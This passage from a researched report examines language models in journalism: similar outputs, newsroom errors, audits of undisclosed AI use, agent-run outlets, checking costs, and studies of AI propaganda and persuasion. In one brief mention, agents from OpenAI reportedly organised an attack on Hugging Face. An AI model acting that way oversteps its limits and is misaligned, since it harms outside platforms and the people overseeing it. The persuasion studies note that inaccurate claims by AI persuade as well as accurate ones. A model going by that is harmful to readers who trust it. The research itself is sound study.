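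These results show that a model can pass a bias test that names a group and fail one that only implies it, but they are too old to show how biased the models of 2026 are. A newsroom could check a model for such bias by giving it the same facts several times, changing only the names, and comparing the stories.

### Similar answers to the same request

Instruction-tuned models can write a varied, coherent article and then produce a very similar one when asked again. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed just two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

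Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that the answers form two groups, but not that they are concentrated. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, 90.2 per cent used a river as a metaphor for time and 3.3 per cent used weaving. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5 per cent used a river. Time was also among the topics with the least varied answers of the twelve they tried, so these figures overstate the general problem.

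Their more serious objection is that the original study had no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models might be reproducing a human habit. The original test for similarity was also too easy to pass. Jiang and colleagues treated a score above 0.8, where 1 means identical, as a sign of convergence. But between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because both answers addressed the same question in a similar style. Pairs from the original study exceeded that score two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

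Other studies do compare models with people. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models with stories by people on the forum r/WritingPrompts, and found that the models' stories were consistently more alike. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), six models gave feedback on essays that was 27 to 50 per cent more similar than feedback from people. When the researchers masked superficial differences, the gap grew to between 48 and 59 per cent, so some of the models' variety was only on the surface.

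Together these results are good evidence that the fault is real, although none of them concerns news. It would do little harm in earnings reports, which AP deliberately made uniform with templates. It matters more for columns and features, where many publications could end up with the same angle and imagery.

### Where the sameness comes from

Researchers have often blamed the similarity of generated answers on the training that follows text prediction. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace at least part of this similarity to the base model. They measured four models after each stage of that training and found that answers were already very similar after the first stage, fine-tuning on written responses. Training on people's preferences and on rewards made them only a little more similar.

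They then fine-tuned a base model on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48 per cent of responses and did not learn the sandwich comparison. It learned the comparison only when the training data included five to seven copies of that example. One example of a metaphor the model already tended to use was enough to make that metaphor more common.

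This suggests that the first stage mostly strengthens existing habits. But the experiment used one model with 8 billion parameters and five topics, and its training set was tiny by commercial standards. The study's base models also came out after ChatGPT, so their training text may have contained chatbot answers, which would make them look more like instruction-tuned models than GPT-3 did.

### Do examples make the text more varied?

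Examples in the prompt can make generated texts more alike. When Fortier and colleagues gave base models only the start of a sentence, the metaphors for time were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with three well-known metaphors, such as love as a battlefield, the models mostly chose a river or a thief. Less common examples reduced the similarity moderately, and examples about nature led to more metaphors about mist and seeds. An editor who wants variety should therefore choose unusual examples and change them often, because the model may otherwise repeat a different set of metaphors.

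Changing the request also helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most models would say. Among answers with a clear main idea, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers had no clear main idea. D K and Hatzel found that neither telling models what to avoid nor changing the temperature made much difference to the models' stories.

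Examples have also had limited success in getting a model to write in a particular person's style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that models struggled to imitate everyday writers even with five samples of their work in the prompt. More samples may not help. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* tested up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best results with five, whereas hundreds of examples had helped in the many-shot experiments on images. The paper suggests that further excerpts may add little new information about an author's style and may make the prompt too long for the model to use well.

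## What happened when publishers used these models?

Language models let publishers produce articles with very little human work. Checking those articles still took people's time, and several publishers printed serious errors because they checked too little. In the summer of 2025, an AI detector flagged about 9 per cent of new articles on American newspaper websites as partly or wholly machine-written, and publishers disclosed the use of AI in few of them. In 2026 some small outlets let AI agents do almost the whole job, from choosing stories to publishing them.

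### Two experiments in 2020

In July 2020 Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, started a blog under a pseudonym and used GPT-3 to write the posts. For each post, he gave the model a headline and an introduction, had it write several versions, and published one with little editing. His first post, which gave advice on feeling unproductive, reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. About 26,000 people visited the blog in two weeks. A few commenters suspected that a machine had written it, but other users voted their comments down.

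Porr chose self-help because he thought GPT-3 was good at attractive language and bad at logic. Self-help also contains few names, dates or figures in which a reader could spot an error.

In September *The Guardian* published an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The newspaper's editors had written the instructions and an opening paragraph, and Porr ran them through GPT-3, which produced eight essays. The editors then took the best parts of each, cut some lines and rearranged others. They explained this in a note below the essay, and added that it had taken less time to edit than many human opinion pieces.

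Porr and *The Guardian* selected GPT-3's texts for quality, and readers did not see the versions they rejected, so the published texts were better than the model's usual output. Brown and colleagues had not allowed this kind of selection in their reader test. Porr and *The Guardian* also gave GPT-3 an opening to continue rather than example articles, so their results depended more on human selection than on few-shot learning.

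### CNET and the Chicago Sun-Times

In November 2022 the American technology site CNET began publishing personal finance guides drafted by an in-house AI tool. Editors outlined each article, then expanded and edited the draft. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to open an attached note to learn about the automation.

One guide said that $10,000 in a savings account at 3 per cent interest would earn $10,300 in the first year. It would actually earn $300, bringing the balance to $10,300. The mistake is easy to miss when reading quickly because $10,300 is the correct balance.

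After the news site Futurism reported this and other errors in January 2023, CNET paused the project and reviewed all 77 articles. It corrected 41 of them. According to its editor-in-chief, only a small number needed substantial correction. The other faults included incomplete company names, transposed digits and vague wording. Some articles also contained phrases too close to other people's work.

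The count overstates how many articles seriously misled readers, but it shows how much the editors had missed. The articles AP produced from templates had contained far fewer errors.

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited the invented titles to real novelists. It said, for example, that Isabel Allende had written a climate novel called *Tidewater Dreams*. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and had not verified it. King Features, a company that sells ready-made articles to newspapers, distributed it in a special section, apparently without checking it. The *Sun-Times* then printed the section without review by its own editors. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the list. The *Sun-Times* later removed the section from its digital edition and did not charge subscribers for it.

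Anyone could have looked up the 15 titles in a few minutes, but the list passed through several organisations, and each could assume that another had checked them.

The models also make mistakes with quotations. In 2026 *The New York Times* published a quotation attributed to the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, that was actually an AI-generated summary of his views. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a list of such mistakes kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, includes the case. Staff at a Cleveland newsroom that uses AI to turn reporters' material into articles told Columbia Journalism Review that the AI was most likely to make mistakes in quotations. Reporters and an editor check the articles, and the newsroom said that no such error had been published.

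### How much of the news is machine-written?

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports an audit of how common the practice is, which individual scandals don't show. Several of the researchers who had tested practised readers collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025 and ran them through the detector Pangram. It labelled 5.2 per cent as machine-written and 3.9 per cent as mixed. The table counts both as flagged.

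| Articles | Flagged |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| News in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* | 0.7% |
| Opinion in the same three papers | 4.6% |

The difference between large and small newspapers comes mainly from a minority of the small ones. When the researchers calculated a separate percentage for each paper, the small papers averaged 8.5 per cent, but half were below 3 per cent. The researchers had circulation figures, mostly from 2019, for only about half of the papers, and only 24 papers counted as large.

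The share of articles that Pangram flagged varied widely by owner. It was more than 15 per cent at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and less than 1 per cent at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, which owns *The Washington Post*. Weather had the highest rate of any subject, at 27.7 per cent. The rate for weather was 81 per cent at Advance Publications, which tells readers that it uses AI for weather reports. A high rate is less worrying for weather than for health, where the rate was 11.7 per cent, because a weather report that starts from reliable data is much like the stories that AP automated with templates.

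Guest contributors wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while the rate for regular columnists was below 0.5 per cent. In a larger collection of 44,803 opinion pieces from the three national papers, the flagged share rose from 0.1 per cent in 2022 to 3.4 per cent in 2025.

Pangram's mistakes can explain only a small part of these results. It flagged 5 of the 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT was new or did not yet exist. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged fewer than 200 of the audit's articles, but it flagged about 17,000. However, the researchers did not run the same check on old weather and sports reports, which are less varied than newspaper opinion pieces.

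Another detector, GPTZero, labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written, which is more disagreement than one might expect. The researchers suggest that the two programs differ because they treat mixed articles differently. That explains only part of the gap, because the comparison already counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI. The true share could be a few percentage points above or below 9.1%.

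Some of the audit's researchers also have an interest in the result. FE News, an education news site, lists four of them as working with Pangram, including its co-founder Max Spero. This is less of a concern because the independent test by Jabarian and Imas also found very few false positives on news.

The Turkish study by Ozdemir gives a much lower figure, about 2.5 per cent. It covers three of the country's most visited news sites, so the best American comparison is the 1.7 per cent at large papers. The classifier's false positives could account for the whole Turkish estimate. The yearly results support that explanation, because they stayed between 1.3 and 3.6 per cent at every site from 2023 to January 2026 and did not rise, which is what a constant error rate would produce.

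Turkish newspapers may be using the technology despite the low rate. In January 2026, one printed a line-up for Fenerbahçe's football match against Aston Villa that included players who had left the club. When Ozdemir asked ChatGPT for a line-up, it gave almost the same names.

### False claims and missing labels

The American researchers also reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and 100 that it had labelled human, looking for claims that were false or that the source material did not support. They found at least one such claim in 41 per cent of the articles labelled machine-written and 5 per cent of those labelled human.

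One article in the *Santa Fe Reporter* gave a government programme's expiry year as 2030 instead of 2027. Most of the quotations in a *Suncoast News* report on a county meeting did not match the transcript. *The Advocate-Messenger*, in an article about its own history, said it printed five days a week, when it printed twice a week.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but with samples of this size, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 20, rather than the often-repeated 8.2. The paper also does not report how the reviewers chose which claims to check, or whether they knew which articles Pangram had flagged. A reviewer who knew might have checked those more closely.

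The comparison also doesn't show that AI caused all of the extra errors. Flagged articles come more often from small papers, which may have fewer editors to catch mistakes of any kind. Some errors could also have come from the people quoted. One example on the researchers' list, a very wrong figure for women on Medicaid, begins with "We know that", which sounds more like a speaker than a reporter. A fairer test would compare flagged and unflagged articles from the same newspaper on the same subject.

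Many flagged articles still seem to have involved some real reporting. Of those with a quotation of more than 50 words, 76 per cent had at least one such quotation that Pangram classified as human.

Newspapers rarely told readers that AI was involved. The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. The 2026 conference version of *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports a similar rate, five in 100. Twelve of the 200 newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and the other 186 had none. The researchers also followed ten reporters who had each published several flagged articles. Pangram flagged 40 per cent of these reporters' work in 2025, and none of the ten disclosed using AI.

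Publishers have a commercial reason to keep quiet about using AI. In a 2025 survey that Ozdemir cites, 62 per cent of people were comfortable with news made entirely by humans, compared with 21 per cent for news made by AI with human oversight and 12 per cent for news made by AI alone. A newspaper that labels its AI articles may therefore lose readers' trust to a competitor that also uses AI but doesn't disclose it.

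Editors sometimes don't know that a writer has used AI. The Australian site Crikey removed a series of articles after learning that the writer had used ChatGPT for editing, which its policy forbade. *The Sydney Morning Herald* removed an article by an academic who admitted to using AI to write it. Tobitt also describes columns that editors accepted from writers who turned out not to exist. In one case, editors at the *Mississippi Free Press* became suspicious only when the name on the invoice did not match the byline.

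The audit recommends that newspapers ask outside contributors to state how they used AI when they submit an article. It also suggests that policies separate uses that need no label, such as grammar checks, from those that do, such as summaries. These measures would be more useful than a general statement that a newspaper uses AI responsibly, although they depend on contributors telling the truth.

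### Newsrooms run by agents

By late 2026, a database of AI projects in journalism listed about 30 outlets built around AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps using tools such as web search. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026), a report for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, describes how some of them work.

RuntimeWire, an American technology site, was the first to publish the story that OpenAI's agents had organised an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had revealed the details in a talk at a security conference. RuntimeWire's founder, Ryan Merket, noticed them in a live transcript and gave it to his AI agents, which compared it with official documents and earlier records of the incident. Merket decided the story was worth publishing. The first version appeared about six minutes after he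 supplied the transcript, and three hours before the technology magazine *Wired* had the story.

The speed is an achievement, but a person, not the agents, recognised the news. The main source was also an official statement, which is much easier to handle than a rumour or a reluctant witness.

Each morning at the Italian site Redazione Zero, one agent using a model from Anthropic and another using a model from OpenAI gather the news separately. The system selects and writes the stories, and other agents check the facts and can block publication. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not read articles before they appear.

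Salmeri's rules forbid all crime and court reporting, medical advice, and information about doses. One false sentence on these subjects can do serious harm. Like AP with its templates, Redazione Zero reduces its risk by limiting what it covers.

The business site Quartz has kept a human byline. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles by the same person on 8 October 2026 and estimated the output at around 20,000 words a day. Most were rewrites of other outlets' stories, on subjects from dog breeds to drug research. In an eight-hour day, 52 articles allow about nine minutes each, which is enough time to read a 400-word article carefully but hardly enough to check its facts.

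### Automated local news

Publishers can make the best case for automation in local news, because many places have no reporters left. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* describes Daily News, an American company that began in October 2026 and had 45 online papers by early December. Its articles come mainly from Citizen Portal, a related company that collects transcripts of public meetings and uses AI to summarise them. Thirty-four of the papers have a human editor, who chooses how many decisions to make, and the other 11 have no local editor.

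Editors pay Daily News at least $299 a month. Once subscriptions cover that fee, the company takes half of any further revenue. One editor, a part-time lawyer in San Jose, spends four to six hours a day running three papers that cover San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland. At a hypothetical subscription price of $5 a month, an editor would need 60 subscribers to cover the minimum fee. A town of a few thousand people might supply that many, but it could not support a reporter's salary.

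Patch, an older local news company, serves even smaller audiences, starting a newsletter for a town as soon as one person signs up. According to Columbia Journalism Review, its AI newsletters have reached 14,000 communities and nearly a million subscribers, or an average of about 70 per community. The newsletters consist largely of links to other outlets, event listings and posts from the neighbourhood network Nextdoor.

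A meeting transcript does not show which parts of the meeting mattered. Detroit One Million, a local site, criticised a Citizen Portal story about a city council meeting in January 2025. The story opened with a "heated exchange" about decorum, which the site considered trivial. A reporter who followed the council might have ignored the argument and written about a vote.

Automated sites can also take the work of the few local reporters who remain. Nota News, a network of 11 sites about county government in several states, had two reporters. In March 2026 its chief executive told Axios that the editorial staff wrote and fact-checked every story (Axios' *AI-powered news sites launch in Henrico and Chesterfield* (2026)). Within days, the publisher of the *Henrico Citizen*, a Virginia newspaper, complained about copied stories. Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found*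 (2026) reports that the network then closed. The copied stories repackaged the newspaper's work and added no new reporting on Henrico County.

### The publishers' case and the critics' case

Publishers argue that AI lets them cover more, faster and at lower cost. Nick Lichtenberg of *Fortune* often gives AI tools a press release or an analyst's note, has them write an article, and edits the result. A *Wall Street Journal* profile republished by The Currency reports that he produced more stories in six months than any of his colleagues in a year. According to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?*, he has written more than 600 stories this way, and AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20 per cent of *Fortune*'s web traffic in the second half of 2025. In the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s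 AI anxieties*, Lichtenberg argues that journalists should welcome machines that quickly gather material for them to check.

The British newspaper *The Independent* says that editors who use its AI tools are six times more productive in economic terms. The figure is the company's own and does not measure accuracy. *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) also gives a smaller but more convincing example. An AI tool at Reach, another British publisher, found a local story about a mill on page 33 of a 35-page planning document. Few newsrooms could pay someone to read every such document, and a reporter can check a lead like that by turning to the page.

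Critics object that the new work falls on the remaining staff. At McClatchy, an American newspaper group, an AI system turns reporters' published stories into new articles, which those reporters must review. In one case described by Columbia Journalism Review, the reporters missed an error they would not have made themselves. The newspaper later removed the line without publishing a correction, apparently against McClatchy's policy. Aspen Digital reports that unions at McClatchy, *The New York Times* and ProPublica have raised formal concerns about AI.

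In *FAccT-Checked*, a review of about 200 publications, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) argue that editorial judgement moves away from journalists. People in the newsroom come to accept a model's choices because the text sounds like their own publication, and technology companies gain power because newsrooms depend on their systems. When something goes wrong, it becomes harder to say who was responsible.

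The review synthesizes existing research and does not measure how often this happens. The *Sun-Times* reading list is a good example of the problem, but the agent-run sites are a partial exception. Merket puts his own name on every RuntimeWire article, and Salmeri accepts responsibility for whatever Redazione Zero publishes. Readers therefore know whom to blame, which is useful after a mistake but does not prevent one.

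Both sides have a point, and much depends on what the model is given. AI can help more people learn about new facts a reporter has gathered or a public document that has gone unread. When it works from somebody else's article, readers get another version of news they could already find, and the model may add errors.

### Cheap drafts and costly checks

Drafting an article with a language model now costs almost nothing. A 400-word article is about 540 tokens, which would cost less than two cents at an assumed price of $30 per million tokens. Using a team of agents that needed 50 times as many tokens would still cost less than a dollar.

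Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations what checking AI output cost them, and none had measured it. Two of the three help to fund his research centre. The most detailed answer came from an editor at *Bergens Tidende*, a regional daily that uses AI to summarise its reporters' stories but does not allow it to write them. The editor estimated that a reporter would take three to five minutes to write a summary. Checking an AI summary takes the reporter between a few seconds and two minutes, and another editor then spends a minute or two on it. About one in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing point, and almost never for an invented fact.

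On these estimates, AI saves a little time. The check is quick because the person doing it has just written the full story. In a survey that Trattner cites, office workers spent nearly 40 per cent of the time AI saved them correcting its work. He suggests this is partly because the checker often has to find out the right answer.

Suppose an article contains 20 factual claims and staff cost $40 an hour. Writing it by hand takes an hour, and prompting a model takes two minutes. Someone who did the reporting can check each claim in half a minute, while someone new to the subject needs three minutes to find and read a source. These figures exclude the time spent on the original reporting.

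| Method | Writing or prompting | Checking | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter writes and checks | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | $47 |
| Model writes, reporter checks | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | $8 |
| Model writes, somebody new to the subject checks | 2 minutes | 60 minutes | $41 |
| Model writes, nobody checks | 2 minutes | None | $1 |

The model cuts the cost by more than 80 per cent when used with a reporter who knows the facts, but by only about 11 per cent with a checker who doesn't. The larger saving therefore requires either paying a reporter to gather the facts, which is expensive, or not checking.

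A person new to the subjects would need 50 hours to check everything in a day's 50 articles. In an eight-hour day, they could spend less than ten minutes on each article, enough to prompt the model and check two or three of the 20 claims. At Scroll, an Indian news site that requires human review, the amount of AI content depends on how much the staff can verify, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025*.

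Templates had less of this problem, because correcting one rule fixed every later story. A newsroom can improve a language model's prompt, but it cannot be sure the next article will be right, so it has to keep checking.

More accurate models make fewer errors, but a full check takes just as long. If each claim has a 98 per cent chance of being right, 50 articles contain about 20 errors, and the slow checker finds one every two and a half hours, at a cost of $100. If the chance rises to 99.5 per cent, there are only five errors, but each takes ten hours and $400 to find. A publisher might reasonably decide that finding a misspelled street name is not worth $400. A false accusation against a named person could cost far more, so it makes sense to check names, quotations and allegations first.

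Another way to save money is to have a second model check the first. VG, Norway's largest newspaper, uses AI to suggest headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 articles a day. Across all newsrooms using the same system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first's attempts in October 2026, before a journalist saw them. This removes some bad suggestions very cheaply, but the rejection rate does not show how many mistakes got past both models. VG still has a journalist check what remains.

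## Has automated writing made deceptive media cheaper or more persuasive?

Language models have almost certainly made deceptive articles cheaper to write. In tests so far, these articles have been about as persuasive as ones that propagandists wrote or copied by hand. In text conversations, however, recent models change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do, although most of the effect fades within months. There is much less evidence about how many people see the material, and cheaper writing does little to increase that number.

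### What OpenAI expected in 2020

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues called the model's ability to write news that people could hardly distinguish from human writing "a concerning milestone". They listed misinformation, spam and fraud among the activities this ability could make easier.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, describes the threat of misuse as not immediate. OpenAI's researchers had been monitoring online forums where people discuss misinformation and fraud. After the release of GPT-2 in 2019, they saw plenty of talk about misusing language models, which rose and fell with press coverage, but little experimentation afterwards and no successful use. Professional threat analysts they consulted had seen no clear change in the operations of state-backed groups.

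Unreliable output was one obstacle. If a program writes 1,000 social media posts and 99 per cent of them make sense, somebody still has to read all 1,000 to find the ten that don't. Brown and colleagues argued that this need for a human filter limited how far an operation could grow, and predicted that malicious groups would take more interest once models became more consistent and easier to steer.

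The argument holds only if the operator cares about the ten bad posts. A newspaper would, but an anonymous account might lose very little by publishing them.

### Credible stories that changed few minds

The earliest experiments used GPT-2. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*, gave three sizes of the model the opening of a *New York Times* report about the American seizure of a North Korean ship. About 1,500 people on Mechanical Turk rated the credibility of the original or a generated version. They found the smallest model's stories much less credible than the original. They found the two larger models' stories as credible as the original, and in one case more credible.

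The researchers had selected the best stories, as a propagandist with some time might do. Their *Appendix* (2020) explains that they discarded output that had bad grammar or factual errors, or that strayed from its subject. They missed an error in one of the smallest model's stories, which gave DPRK, North Korea's official abbreviation, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father.

A second experiment tested whether such stories change opinions. People read a story about immigration from Fox News, the *Huffington Post* or the Associated Press, or a GPT-2 version of it, sometimes with a notice that the text was machine-written. No story changed readers' views on immigration. Kreps and colleagues conclude that a story can sound credible without persuading anyone. That distinction is fair, but the human-written stories had no effect either, so the result is stronger evidence that opinions on immigration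 are settled than that GPT-2 was weak.

### Short messages from GPT-3

GPT-3 changed some opinions in a 2021 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, tested the model on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. It found that GPT-3 excelled at producing many short messages on one theme and performed well at turning a headline into a medium-length story. In one test, people read five short messages about sanctions on China that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected, and the share of people who opposed the sanctions doubled.

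The findings drew heavy press coverage. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) called the results of pairing such software with experienced operators "nothing less than frightening", and a *Wired* headline said that GPT-3 could dupe human readers. The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) objected that GPT-3 was not duping anyone on its own, because people had to pick out the usable messages. That is a reasonable complaint about the headlines, though CSET had been open about people selecting the messages. Describing a result as a doubling can also make it sound bigger than it is, since a rise from 5 to 10 per cent is a doubling.

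But The Next Web exaggerated in the other direction. It claimed that GPT-3 was at least as likely to produce gibberish as a sensible answer, which the 2020 reader tests had already contradicted. It also claimed that troll farms had no immediate use for such a system, but within three years a Russian-linked website was using one.

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) compared tweets written by GPT-3 with tweets by ordinary Twitter users on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They asked 697 people to judge whether each tweet was accurate.

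| Tweets | Written by users | Written by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| False tweets that people recognised as false | 92% | 89% |
| True tweets that people recognised as true | 72% | 84% |

Readers judged GPT-3's false tweets accurate slightly more often than users' false tweets, but its advantage with true tweets was four times as large. GPT-3 was compared with ordinary users, not professional propagandists, and readers who judged a tweet accurate did not necessarily change their minds because of it.

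### Propaganda articles

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison for full articles. The study used six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert campaigns with probable links to Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each of the six subjects. As in the original news test, its prompt contained three example articles on other subjects.

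In December 2021, researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of six subjects and gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything about them.

| What people had read on the subject | Agreed with the article's main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% |
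| GPT-3 articles from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| The best of those articles on each subject | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original articles. When GPT-3 had a little human help, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The last row probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve, because Goldstein and colleagues used the same survey answers to choose the best articles and to measure how persuasive they were. If readers were evenly divided, about 400 read each article. Picking the highest-scoring of three equally persuasive articles would then add about two points by chance. The original articles' scores were not inflated this way because there was only one original on each subject.

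These effects are far larger than any in the immigration experiment, probably because of the topics. Many Americans have firm views on immigration, but few have considered whether sanctions caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria, and an article may be the only thing they have read about it. The survey measured agreement just after reading, so it does not show how long the effects lasted.

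The same experiments help to test the argument about reliability. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended claim, and 22 of 102 attempts in the Twitter study failed to produce a false tweet, so GPT-3 was much less reliable than the 99 per cent in the example from 2020. Human filtering helped, but a propaganda operation could manage without it, since publishing all 18 articles unread would have lowered readers' agreement by only about two points.

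Labeling a text as machine-written may not make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which messages about public policy moved the views of over 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points. Labels attributing the messages to AI or to a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the labels. In the GPT-2 experiment, a notice made some partisan readers find a story less credible, so labels may affect trust in a text more than they affect its influence.

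### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's particular objection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent models with human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

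The human debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
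| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the improvement of about one point could be due to chance.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive.

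Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants' suspicions that their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. These are correlations, and limiting the AI changed both how fast it replied and how long its replies were, so the experiment does not prove that the number of claims caused the difference. But it gives little reason to expect people to notice false claims during a fast conversation.

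In a fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the canvassers was roughly 1.5 to 12 pence, so the AI's threefold advantage is only a rough estimate.

The effects had mostly faded months later. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

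Chatbots may also be less persuasive when their arguments are hidden in everyday conversations. Each of these conversations was about a single policy or charity, and the participants had chosen to take part. In everyday use, the subject might seldom come up, leaving few chances to persuade.

None of these comparisons shows that a conversation persuades much better than an article. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people, but both held conversations. Argyle et al. (2025) tested the format more directly and found no evidence that interacting with an AI or reading a tailored message had much more effect than reading a generic one. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

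### What a false article costs

An honest publisher saves little by using a language model if someone new to the subject has to check every claim. In the earlier example, the saving was about 11 per cent. A propagandist can skip the checking and save about 97 per cent of the cost of writing by hand.

Without AI, a deceptive site can also copy articles from elsewhere instead of writing them by hand. DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, belonged to a Russian influence operation that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. For years, the site mostly copied articles from other outlets and changed little except the name. In September 2023, it began using AI to rewrite them with a political slant. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied 22,889 of its articles from before and after the change.

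The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the change. This comparison leaves out two quiet months just before the change, which would have made the increase look larger. The site also covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers then had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. The newer articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible.

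This is the best evidence from a real campaign that AI can increase output without a clear loss of quality. It is weaker evidence that AI lowers costs. Copying an article takes almost no work, so cheaper writing does not fully explain why the site published more. The operators also used AI to score possible articles, which may have saved time, or they may have decided to expand. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other changes could have contributed to the increase and that the operation's costs are unknown.

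DC Weekly also shows that propagandists may care little about mistakes. The site published a few articles that still contained notes from the model revealing the slant the operators had requested. A human reviewer would easily have caught them. The notes helped researchers establish what the site was doing, but the operation continued, and similar sites appeared after its exposure.

### How common is it?

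Brown and colleagues were right that more capable models would attract propagandists, and DC Weekly adopted one a little over three years later. In *Machine-Made Media*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) trained a detector for machine-written text and ran it on 12.9 million articles from 3,074 news sites. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the machine-written share rose from 3.6 to 16.2 per cent on sites that other researchers had classed as unreliable, and from 9.4 to 16.8 per cent on mainstream sites.

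The January 2022 figure for mainstream sites looks too high for a time before ChatGPT. Many of those articles were about finance, sport and COVID-19 statistics, so the detector was probably counting template-based stories. It may also have misclassified newer human writing as machine text, because all the human articles in its training data came from before 2019. The increase on unreliable sites is therefore more informative than the level. Hanley and Durumeric estimated that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led to a rise of 2.56 percentage points on misinformation sites and only 0.19 on large mainstream ones.

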